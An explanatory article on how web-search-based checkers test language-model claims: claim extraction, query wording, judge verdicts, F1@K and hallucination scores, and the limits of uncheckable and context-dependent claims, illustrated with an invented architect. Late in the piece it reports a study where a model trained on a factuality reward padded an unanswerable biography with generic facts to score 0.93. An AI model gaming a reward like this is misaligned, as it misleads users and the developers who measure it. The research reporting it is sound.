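# Limits of web search as a check on AI-generated claims: missing evidence, unreliable sources and uncheckable statements

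## How a search-based checker works

A search-based checker automatically tests whether text from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is true. The checker splits the text into claims, each a single factual statement that makes sense on its own. It searches the web for evidence on each claim and passes the results to a second language model, the judge, which gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is *supported* when the evidence contains the claim, *contradicted* when it contains something incompatible with the claim, and *insufficient* when it contains neither. The checker then combines the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

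Researchers use such scores to rank models by accuracy, and developers can use them as a reward in training. People can also do the checking. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check biographies of 110 to 155 words against Wikipedia, at a cost of about 4 dollars per biography.

### Why checkers work claim by claim

A reader learns very little from a single verdict on a whole text, and not much more from a verdict on each sentence. Min and colleagues found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and that 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. Under a strict rule that gives a text zero for any error, a text that is two-thirds right scores the same as one that is nine-tenths wrong. Annotators tend to disagree about labels such as "partly supported" because each has to decide how much support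 is enough.

FActScore uses a language model to break a biography into short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A judge then marks each sentence as supported or not supported by Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage supported. When people did the judging in 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which searched the web before answering, scored 71%.

FActScore measures whether a source the reader trusts supports the facts in a text, not whether those facts are true. Min and colleagues state that the score assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because that pair comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. The next checkers used the open web, which does not come close to meeting them.

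SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so it could handle subjects other than people's lives. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for extracting claims, then rewrites each claim to stand alone and discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted nearly everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home, starting with the claim that Longwood House is a place.

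The checker VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail about time, place and identity for a reader to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. Three annotators made 360 choices between VeriScore's lists of claims and those of another checker, SAFE, across eight kinds of text. They preferred SAFE's list 26 times.

### An invented example

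Suppose that a language model writes the following biography. The architect, the town and the records are all invented.

> Arthur Pellow was an English architect who designed the public library at Tarrant Cross, which opened in 1934. He began an apprenticeship with a joiner in 1911, and from 1931 he ran his practice with the surveyor Henry Moore. He also designed the town's bandstand. He was the most underrated library architect of his generation.

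The text yields five claims.

| Claim | The facts of the case |
|---|---|
| Pellow designed the Tarrant Cross library, which opened in 1934. | True. A heritage register and several newspapers record it. |
| Pellow began an apprenticeship with a joiner in 1911. | True. The only record is a paper register in the county archive. |
| Pellow designed the bandstand at Tarrant Cross. | False. A travel site with no named author repeats the story. |
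| Pellow was the most underrated library architect of his generation. | An evaluation, which no record could settle. |
| From 1931 Pellow ran his practice with the surveyor Henry Moore. | True. One local-history page mentions this Moore; thousands of pages are about the sculptor Henry Moore. |

### The five steps

First, a language model extracts the claims by reading the text, usually a sentence at a time, and writing out what each sentence asserts. It needs context to replace "he" with "Pellow", so VeriScore also shows it up to three sentences before each sentence and one after. If the model drops the word "surveyor" from the claim about the business partner, little in the claim distinguishes this Henry Moore from the sculptor. The model should also leave out the evaluation of Pellow at this step, but with FActScore or SAFE it would probably keep it.

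Checkers can make mistakes when extracting claims, and they differ widely in how many they extract. In a single case, a 19-sentence response from which SAFE extracted 57 claims, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, counted 39 faults, including vague claims, repetitions and omissions. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, ran several checkers on the same larger set of responses and found that SAFE produced 94 claims per response, VeriScore 34 and FaStfact 17. Since most scores divide by the number of claims, two checkers could score the same text differently even if both judged every claim correctly.

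Next the checker needs a query. VeriScore uses the claim itself. SAFE has a model write several queries in turn, using the results of earlier searches. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which checked encyclopedia articles written by language models, searched only for the name of each article's subject, so that the article's wording could not bias the search towards evidence that agreed with it. Each choice has a drawback for Pellow. Searching for his name alone may bring up the library and nothing about the joiner, while searching for the full claim about his partner brings up the sculptor Henry Moore, because the claim contains that name.

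The checker next sends its query to a search tool, which can return only the pages in its index. No page in any index holds the apprenticeship register, so the search for that claim finds nothing useful, however well the query is worded. For the other claims, the tool typically returns ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows beneath the link. Many checkers never open the pages. Wan and colleagues found that the average snippet was 24 words long and the average page about 7,000. Their checker downloads the pages, cuts them into passages and keeps the passages that best match the wording of the claim. Saeed and Razniewski instead limited the search to Wikipedia and 133 other sites that they had vetted. Such a list would exclude the travel site with the bandstand story and very likely the local-history page as well.

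The judge then compares the claim with the evidence. Song and colleagues' rule considers each part of the claim. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts: the founding, the year and the place. The claim is supported if every part is supported by some search result and no result contradicts any part. It is contradicted if at least one part is contradicted by some result and supported by none. It is inconclusive if some part is neither supported nor contradicted, or is both, so this verdict covers both missing and conflicting evidence.

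As written, these definitions overlap. A claim fits two verdicts if the evidence contradicts one part and doesn't address another. Wang and colleagues resolve this in their checker by rejecting the whole sentence if any part is contradicted. Wan and colleagues separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence, and they add a label for claims that should not have been extracted, which are then left out of the count.

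The rule doesn't consider who published a page, so the claim that Pellow designed the bandstand is rated *supported* because it appears on the travel site. The claim about the partner may be misjudged for a different reason. Ten snippets about a sculptor who was busy with other things in 1931 may lead the judge to rate it *insufficient*, or *contradicted* if the judge mistakes the two men for one.

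### From verdicts to a score

The last step aggregates the verdicts. Let S be the number of supported claims, n the number of claims and K the number of supported claims that one would expect from a good answer. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

P = S / n

FActScore stops at this point, which rewards caution: a model that writes one safe sentence scores 100%. SAFE therefore added a measure of recall, and VeriScore adopted it:

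R = min(S / K, 1)

The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller number:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

(The VeriScore paper prints S as a count already divided by n, and then divides by n again to get precision. The formulas make sense only with S as a plain count.)

Suppose the problems described above occur when Pellow's biography is checked. The extractor drops the evaluation, which leaves n = 4. The checker labels the library and bandstand claims supported, the apprenticeship claim insufficient and the partnership claim contradicted, so S = 2. With K = 5, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1@K is 0.44. A checker that got everything right would find S = 3 and a score of 0.67. The actual score is a third lower than that, and one of the two claims counted as supported is false. If the extractor had kept the evaluation and the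 checker had labelled it insufficient, n would be 5 and the score 0.40. VeriScore would not show which problem had occurred, because its scoring merges *contradicted* and *insufficient* into "unsupported".

The choice of K affects a model's score as much as any single verdict does. For each kind of text, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the responses in their comparison, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of everyday chatbot requests. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many claims the other models made. On a set of questions with short answers, where K was 4, GPT-4o made 3.4 claims per answer and had 74.7% of them supported. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher because it made 5.5 claims per answer, although only 72.7% were supported. Song and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether longer answers deserve this advantage.

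Wan and colleagues also object that K is derived from the extraction step, though it should be independent of that step's errors, and that a model can add trivial facts beyond K without penalty. In their version, human annotators count the claims in each response, and the score falls when S is above or below that count. This removes the reward for padding, but it also defeats most of the purpose of measuring recall, since a response with a single true claim now meets its own target exactly.

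*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) changed the formula in another way. Its recall divides the number of all claims, supported or not, by K, so an unsupported claim lowers precision and raises recall. Scores called F1@K are therefore not always the same quantity.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work was motivated by the time and computation that all these steps take. Rajendhran and colleagues calculated that VeriScore needs about 100 seconds to check an average response, which has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. This requires 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the judge. Their replacement uses each sentence as a search query, joins the snippets together, and has one small trained model extract and judge all the claims in a single pass. It runs 6.6 times as fast. Its scores for individual responses correlate with VeriScore's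 at 0.80, but agreement with another checker is weak evidence that the scores match the facts. The two systems also often retrieved different evidence. Searching with whole sentences found only 17% of the pages that VeriScore's queries had found.

SAFE runs a fixed number of searches for every claim, easy or hard, while other checkers adjust the number to the claim. In *FIRE* (2024), by Xie, Xing and colleagues, the model can give a verdict before any search. If it does search, it then either gives a verdict or issues another query, up to a limit. This cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average, with accuracy about the same or slightly better. FaStfact similarly skips the search when the extracting model gives a definite verdict with high confidence.

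Wang and colleagues question whether sentences should be split at all. Their checker keeps each sentence whole and maps the links it makes between people, places, dates and things. The judge assesses a simple sentence directly and a complicated one link by link. If the evidence leaves a link unresolved, the checker writes a narrower claim about that link and searches again.

They also tested the second search by itself, on every sentence with an unresolved link. Without a second search, the checker caught only 16% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as unsupported when it used ten snippets, and 11% when it used twenty. With ten snippets and a second, better-aimed search, it caught 52%, but the share of supported sentences that it recognised fell from 95% to 89%.

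*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the fixed sequence of steps. It trains one model to run the whole check, choosing each step as it goes. The model lists the claims, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same subject. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short memo of what the results contain, and reuses the memo for related claims. To teach it this process, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the correct verdicts and wrote 1,447 worked demonstrations.

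Grouping could help or hurt the check on Pellow. A search about the man and his practice might find the local-history page and settle the claims about both the partnership and the library. It could equally return ten pages about the library, leaving the claims about the joiner and the bandstand without a search of their own.

In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, EAVer made about 3 searches per response, against 16 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE. It was also more accurate than the older search-based checkers on a benchmark labelled by human annotators. On a measure that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, EAVer scored 74.1 out of 100, and FIRE, the best of the older checkers, scored 69.3.

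On a different test set, EAVer's accuracy did not rise steadily with its confidence. Its verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it had marked high confidence, 67% of those marked medium and 80% of those marked low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that partly familiar claims lead to broad queries. For instance, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

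The rate of false support is the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes as supported. On the human-labelled benchmark, EAVer still passed 36% of these claims, compared with 90% for its underlying model before training and without search. Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, passed 42% without search.

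## Claims that a search cannot settle

A web search cannot settle a claim that no evidence could prove or disprove. No page could settle whether Arthur Pellow was the most underrated library architect of his generation, so a better query, index or judge would not help. Ordinary chatbot answers contain many such sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, studied answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web before it replies. Their annotators found that only 63% of the sentences contained a statement that evidence could show to be true or false.

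Even people who know the subject find the line hard to draw. The three annotators' agreement was 0.44 in their first practice round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements, they reached 0.72 on the final set.

### Kinds of uncheckable claim

Suppose that a longer biography of Pellow contained these sentences, all of them invented.

| Kind | Sentence | Difficulty |
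|---|---|---|
| Opinion or advice | Visitors should see the library before anything else in the town. | It is neither true nor false. |
| Evaluation | The library is a masterpiece of careful planning. | There is no agreed standard for a masterpiece. |
| Private experience | Pellow felt nervous at the opening. | Probably nobody published it. |
| Vague statement | The library has several notable features. | Almost any building would fit. |
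| Prediction | The library will need a new roof by 2040. | It has not happened yet. |
| Causal statement | The library made Pellow's reputation. | The evidence has to show the effect, not just the library and the reputation. |
| Negative statement | No English architect had designed a round library before. | A search cannot go through every earlier building. |
| Summary | Pellow's buildings grew plainer as he aged. | The evidence is spread over his whole career. |

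An extractor can drop opinions and advice without losing facts if it detects when the same sentence also contains a fact. One Copilot answer described an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, deletes the opinion and keeps the number.

Claims about private experience can be true or false even when a search finds no evidence about them. Song and colleagues found "My grandpa assembled a TV" among the claims that SAFE extracted. A search would almost certainly find nothing about this, and the text would score lower as a result.

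Some claims are vaguer than others. "All My Sons has key themes", another of SAFE's claims, would fit any play. A more typical case is the claim that a particular journal published a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine in 2019. Song and colleagues' annotators could not reach a verdict because the claim did not identify the review. A comparison can be vague even when all the figures are public. *FactBench* (Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two graphics cards whose memory bandwidths differ by a "relatively small" amount. Whether the difference is small depends on what the reader wants to do with the card.

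A search can find only other people's predictions about a future event and the reasons they give. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reuses a rule from FactBench that treats plain speculation about the future as unverifiable but accepts statements of the form "if X happened, Y would occur". The condition makes the claim more precise, but the event may not have happened, so a claim can pass this rule and still get no verdict.

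Negative statements are easier to refute than to support. A single earlier round library would refute the claim about Pellow's, but ten pages that mention no such library are hardly evidence for it, unless one of the writers had looked for one. Direct support would most likely come from a page that simply repeats the claim. Claims that a scientific result is new have the same problem. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of 800 claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, treats judgements about novelty as subjective because the paper under review cannot settle them. But whether anybody had done the work before is a factual question, so "subjective" here partly means that the answer is not in the paper. The two language models that labelled the claims disagreed about 38% of the 356 subjective ones and 41% of the 444 factual ones, so the subjective claims were no more contentious than the rest.

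Summaries matter most for deep research agents, which are language models that read many sources and write a long report. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check such reports in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims in the reports, knowing which were true and which were false. Four-fifths contained a planted error, and the rest were narrow claims that a cited source supported. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while rejecting every one would have scored 80%. Given this mix of claims, the specialists must have accepted between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

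Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable models. The test claims could therefore be checked, but not in the way a simple search-based checker works. Huang and colleagues note that a single claim in such a report can take hours to verify.

### Checking the parts does not check the whole

VeriScore defines a verifiable claim as "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". This definition suits biographies, which mostly consist of events (changes) and states (conditions that hold, such as Westborough being a town in Worcester, Massachusetts). It works less well for explanations. Song and colleagues show this with a sentence about Chuck Norris, who won a world karate championship in 1968. It states that the victory "solidified" his standing among the world's top martial artists. The sentence could describe one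 state of solidifying, or one event and two states. Song and colleagues don't settle which, and they call their definition a working one.

Suppose the checker splits the sentence into two claims and finds one page confirming that Norris won the championship and another confirming that people regarded him as one of the best. Both claims could be true even if the victory had not affected his reputation. To test "solidified", someone would have to compare his reputation before and after the victory and rule out other reasons for any change. A search is more likely to find a profile whose author also wrote "solidified", perhaps with no better evidence.

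Checking a sentence as a whole can miss unsupported parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the judge marked a statement with several parts as supported when the evidence covered only some of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting a statement helps only if the checker matches evidence to each part and judges the parts reliably. Even then, the link between the parts goes untested unless someone writes it as a separate claim.

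Extractors often leave such links out. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four annotators 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had taken from chatbot answers. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One answer explained that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the price fall without the "if", which turned a conditional statement into a forecast. It also missed the causal link in the same answer. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per answer and missed 1.24 causal or temporal links. *MedScore* (2025) describes the same loss of conditions in claims from medical answers, where the safety of advice can depend on a condition.

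Liu and colleagues tried to repair these faults by having three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links, then having a model rewrite or add claims. This produced 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method, and the rewriting step cut missing links by 37%. A repaired claim lets the judge check the right thing, but it is longer and needs more evidence to support it.

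### Eighty claims and their evidence

In 2024, Song and colleagues studied what happens when such claims are checked by web search. They read 80 claims that GPT-4o had made in simple explanations and in continuations of recent non-fiction books. They chose 40 claims that VeriScore had marked supported and 40 that it had not, so the sample shows what the claims in each group were like but not how common each verdict is.

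The supported claims read like sentences from an encyclopedia, and the search results contained much the same information in similar words. One claim was that Indigenous women in Australia "were not fully enfranchised until much later". A snippet gave the year as 1962, six decades after other Australian women gained the vote.

None of the unsupported claims had direct evidence against it. In some cases the search results did not mention part of the claim, and in others they did not connect its parts. One claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era. Other claims, such as that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world, would have needed a judgement based on many documents. Another claim was that a field manoeuvre in the Philippines was executed flawlessly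 because of the leadership and strategic acumen of a man named Marshall. A military record might confirm the manoeuvre, but it would probably not show how much of the success was due to Marshall.

Song and colleagues could not tell whether the unsupported claims were false or just beyond what a judge could work out from snippets. They then tried to settle 15 inconclusive claims from a separate set by hand. Two were too vague to check. Opening the full page settled one, which concerned the web framework Angular. They searched further for the remaining 12 and found only weak evidence against one, about chemical reactions in batteries. The other 11 were specific enough to look up, but they still could not settle them. The sample is tiny, and an agent in 2026 could search for longer than they did, but opening more pages would not have been enough by itself.

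Length is a rough sign of how hard a claim is to check by search. Song and colleagues compared 200 of FActScore's claims from biographies with 200 claims from GPT-4's simple explanations. The biography claims averaged 7 words and the explanatory claims 12, and the longest were 18 and 25 words. Part of the gap may come from the extractors, since FActScore splits sentences more finely than VeriScore. But finer splitting would not have shortened many of the longer claims much. For example, splitting a claim about "travellers and crusaders" in two would still leave long statements about how medieval people depended on established infrastructure for clean water.

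A later audit, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), also found that VeriScore's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. Two annotators judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected.

### Extracting too much or too little

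The obvious remedy is to extract only claims that a search could settle, as VeriScore tries to do. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit posts and stories, choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments and marked 19 of those 26 as close calls. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the texts.

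For one text, a schoolchild's post about a geometry test, one list contained seven claims, including "I refer to my friend as J", and the other was empty. Annotators would understandably prefer the empty list. But the comparison left out SAFE's last step, which discards irrelevant claims and might have removed some of the clutter. Annotators also chose which list was better overall, and that choice doesn't show how many checkable claims the better list missed.

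Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model break each sentence into small pieces of information and label each piece as checkable or not. They then compared these pieces with the claims that each extractor produced.

| Extractor | Checkable pieces that it captured | Uncheckable pieces that it left out |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |

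VeriScore left out nearly all the uncheckable material but missed 44% of what a search might have settled. SAFE extracted most of the checkable material, but also about three-quarters of the uncheckable material. Claimify came close to the better of the two on each measure. However, its developers designed this test, and the same model, GPT-4o, extracted the claims and labelled the pieces, so Claimify's lead might shrink in other tests. The difference between SAFE and VeriScore is large enough that it would probably remain.

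Both kinds of error distort the score. Suppose that an answer contains 20 true claims, 4 false ones and 6 harmless opinions, and that every search works perfectly. A checker that extracts everything finds support for 20 of 30 statements, so precision is 67%. Without the opinions, precision is 20 out of 24, or 83%, which describes the answer more fairly. But if the model had worded its four false claims so vaguely that the extractor dropped them too, precision would be 100%, even though the answer would be no more accurate and would tell the reader less. A developer who used this score as a reward in training could unintentionally teach the model to be vague.

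Extractors make this choice in different ways. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools, tells its extractor to "prefer recall over precision", which means including a doubtful claim rather than missing a good one. Claimify is more careful and first removes uncheckable content, then looks for ambiguity, then splits the rest into claims. If it cannot resolve which of two readings is right, it drops the whole sentence.

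That rule avoids blaming the model for a misreading of its answer, but it also throws away facts. One Copilot answer mentioned "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi might have made the announcement or created the project, so Claimify discarded the sentence. On either reading, somebody announced a winning project on that date, and a search could have checked that much. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a claim-extraction contest, copies the rule, with explicit instructions to discard ambiguous sentences even when parts of them are clear and verifiable.

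Filtering for relevance causes similar problems. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's full procedure on five texts, its relevance filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of them dated the construction of Castello Maniace in Sicily to 1232–1239, in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles. The other 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, which a good extractor would not have produced.

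Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter to VeriScore and got a similar result. Where their two annotators agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. For models that gave long answers, it lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general requests. Because the filter wrongly removed so many claims, Amatya and colleagues treat these drops as upper limits.

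Leaving irrelevant claims in can be worse. Amatya and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on the number and share of supported claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reply contained no facts about Suarez but earned a factuality reward of 0.93, where the limit is 1.

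Another problem arises when the extractor finds no claims in an answer, because precision is then zero divided by zero. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of zero, so a model that mostly gave one-word answers to general requests had a precision of 10%. When they left out the answers without claims, the figure rose to 78%. Neither figure summarizes the model well, because its answers rarely contained anything a checker could test.

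The filters are also inconsistent. When VeriScore was run twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them, although many of the differences may have been in wording. The filters still let some uncheckable material through. Both annotators decided that 24 of the 300 claims in the audit were not claims at all. In 2024, Song and colleagues' extractor found claims even in fiction, though only 0.03 per sentence, or roughly one in a story of average length, compared with 2.31 per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books.

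### Checkers with an "undecidable" verdict

A checker can keep some doubtful claims and give them a separate verdict instead of removing them all in advance. VERIFY, the checker that Bayat and colleagues built for FactBench, first labels each piece of an answer by type, such as fact, claim, instruction or disclaimer. It uses "claim" in a narrower sense than usual, for statements that may be subjective or depend on context. It searches for evidence only on facts and claims, then rates each one supported, unsupported or undecidable. *Undecidable* includes the cases covered by *insufficient*, and also statements that are ambiguous or only partly correct.

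This approach still depends on the extraction step. Bayat and colleagues hired annotators to examine 4,467 pieces that VERIFY had extracted and passed for checking. In 17% of cases, at least one of a piece's two annotators considered it unverifiable or too unclear to stand alone.

The separate verdict for undecidable claims helped to explain a surprising result from 2024, when Bayat and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable. But on the hardest questions, VERIFY found support for 70.1% of the smaller model's claims and 68.6% of the larger one's. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims but more undecidable ones, largely because it used adjectives such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known". With only two verdicts,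 it would have looked more prone to error than the smaller model.

VERIFY also has a score that penalises undecidable claims less than unsupported ones. Let U be the number of unsupported claims, D the number of undecidable claims and V the number of claims checked. The hallucination score, for which lower is better, is:

H = (U + 0.5D) / √V

An answer with 16 claims, of which 2 are unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores (2 + 4/2) / √16 = 1. The square root is meant to keep many correct claims from offsetting the errors in a long answer, and it also makes an answer twice as long, with the same share of errors, score about 41% worse.

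The weight of 0.5 came from a manual check of 570 undecidable claims, in which two annotators found that 57% were factual and 43% were not. The factual share ranged from 51% for the larger Llama model to 68% for GPT-4o, so a single weight scores GPT-4o's undecidable claims too low. A person could settle at least 57% of the claims that VERIFY had labelled undecidable, so for those claims the checker had either failed to find the evidence or failed to recognise it.

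## How a badly worded query loses the evidence

A badly worded query can cause a checker to miss a page that is in the index. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) examined wrong answers from four OpenAI and Anthropic models that had searched the web before answering. In tests run in August 2026, two annotators blamed the query for 50 to 60% of the failures on fixed facts and 39 to 47% of those on recent facts. In the other cases the query was sound, but the models found poor or outdated pages or misread good ones. When asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter.

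The percentages are rough. Kale reports sampling 150 wrong answers per model on fixed facts, but GPT-5 answered 90.7% of the 783 questions correctly, so it gave only about 73 wrong answers. The models were also answering questions, not checking claims. Checking adds a difficulty because a claim already contains an answer, which may be false.

### Six faults

These queries concern Arthur Pellow, the invented architect. "Whispering bandstand" is a nickname that only the unreliable travel site uses.

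| Fault | Bad query | Repaired query |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim pasted in | Arthur Pellow designed the Tarrant Cross library, which opened in 1934 | Tarrant Cross library architect |
| Missing context | He opened the practice in 1931 | Arthur Pellow architect practice 1931 |
| Shared name | Henry Moore partner 1931 | Henry Moore surveyor Tarrant Cross |
| Too many conditions | Arthur Pellow joiner apprenticeship 1911 surveyor Henry Moore 1931 bandstand | Arthur Pellow apprenticeship |
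| Wording that no good page uses | Pellow whispering bandstand | Tarrant Cross bandstand history |
| Claim presupposed | Why did Pellow design the bandstand? | Who designed the Tarrant Cross bandstand? |

A claim pasted whole into a search engine usually contains words that the right page does not. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (Kazemi, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that edited claims and searched for the Wikipedia passages that settled them. The program could delete a word, replace it with a synonym, add a synonym or put a verb in the present tense. Deletions made up 77% of the helpful edits, partly because it could delete any word but could find synonyms only for some. A model trained on the helpful edits raised the score for ranking relevant passages near the top from 26.8 to 33.1 out of 100. Random edits lowered the score to 21.4, so shortening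 a query helps only if the right words are removed.

A query rewritten by a model can also work less well than the original sentence. Kale searched Google for each question about a recent fact and gave four models a summary of the top two results. Each model's accuracy was 19 to 25 percentage points higher than with its own search tool. This comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because the search systems differed and the models sometimes did not use their own tools. The questions were also chosen to be answerable with one query, which many claims are not.

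A query with too many conditions may describe a page that doesn't exist. One page might cover Pellow's apprenticeship and another might cover his partner, with no page covering both. A strict search then returns nothing, and a looser one returns whichever pages match the most words.

### Missing context and shared names

Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulations. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the judge would reject the claim even though it was true in the context of the podcast.

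A shared name can also lead to the right verdict based on evidence about the wrong person. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence about Stephen Miller, whom some have called the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker would accept the claim.

Some vague phrases need no repair. In a claim about the halted Florida recount, for example, "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose testing whether missing context changes the verdict, instead of asking people whether a claim looks complete. They took claims from four extractors, had a model write a second version of each with as much context as possible, and searched for the two versions separately, using two search set-ups.

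Adding the context changed the verdict for 11.5 to 13.5% of claims. For 6.5 to 8.2%, the short version was supported and the full version was not, so leaving out the context had made the text look better supported than it was. For 4.4 to 5.9%, only the full version was supported. For another 7.0 to 9.8%, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one, as with the two Millers.

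Adding context to a claim can also make a search miss evidence. For 5.3 to 6.5% of claims, the search for the full version missed evidence that supported it and that the search for the short version had found. Added context therefore made searches miss evidence about as often as it helped them find it. Some of these misses may be mistakes by the judge, which was also a language model. A sensible checker would give the judge the full claim but also search with shorter queries. VeriScore cannot do this because it uses the claim itself as its query.

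### Which rewordings found medical evidence

*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) describes how people repair queries. Two annotators searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for evidence on 1,448 claims from English-language tweets. Each search began with the medical terms from the claim, joined by AND. For the claim that an H2 blocker treats SpO2, the query was "(H2 blocker) AND (SpO2)". The annotators read the titles and abstracts of the first five results. If those did not settle the claim, they had three minutes to find evidence by changing the query.

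The annotators found evidence for 1,001 claims, 757 with the first query and 244 only after rewording it. The other 447 claims stayed unverifiable. Stopping after the first query would have left 48% of the claims without evidence, instead of 31%.

Wührl and colleagues examined 50 of the successful rewordings and counted 56 changes.

| Change | Times | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an informal term | 18 | Rona | corona |
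| Use a more general term | 11 | Vit C 500mg | Vitamin C |
| Spell out an abbreviation | 10 | IBS | irritable bowel syndrome |
| Use a more specific term | 8 | delta | delta AND Covid |
| Replace a brand name with the active ingredient | 4 | Tecentriq | Atezolizumab |
| Add the relation between the terms | 2 | fever AND Ivermectin | fever side effect of Ivermectin |
| Other | 3 | elevated Uric acid levels | Uric acid AND lower |

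Most of these changes replaced a tweet's wording with that of a journal article. Chatbots rarely write "Rona", so the most common change would probably help less with their claims. Doses, abbreviations and brand names would still cause problems. The sample contains only successful rewordings, so it doesn't show how often each change fails.

A better query might also have found evidence for some of the 447 unverifiable claims. The annotators were fairly or very confident that evidence existed for 21% of them, including a claim that 100 to 200 mg of magnesium glycinate helps the immune system. They were confident that none existed for 24%, and they could not judge the rest.

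Claims that one thing does *not* cause or treat another were especially hard to verify. The first query cannot explain this, because it contained only the two medical terms whether the claim said "causes" or "does not cause". A likelier reason is that researchers publish fewer negative results.

### When the query borrows the claim's wording

A query can also return many pages but miss the evidence if its wording leads to pages that repeat the claim. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments in which people in the United States judged popular news articles. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, but their agreement was only moderate (0.42, where 1 is perfect).

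In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rejected the article, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted it changed theirs to "false or misleading". The effect was about as large when people judged articles three to six months after publication, and for articles about Covid-19. In the fifth experiment, where people had to search and a browser extension recorded it, the increase was 10.7 points.

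In Aslett and colleagues' study, about 9% of queries were the exact headline or web address of the article being checked. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Much of the gap remained when the original article was excluded, at 57% against 18%. One article had warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Searching for a phrase that only unreliable pages use leads to a data void, in which those pages fill the results.

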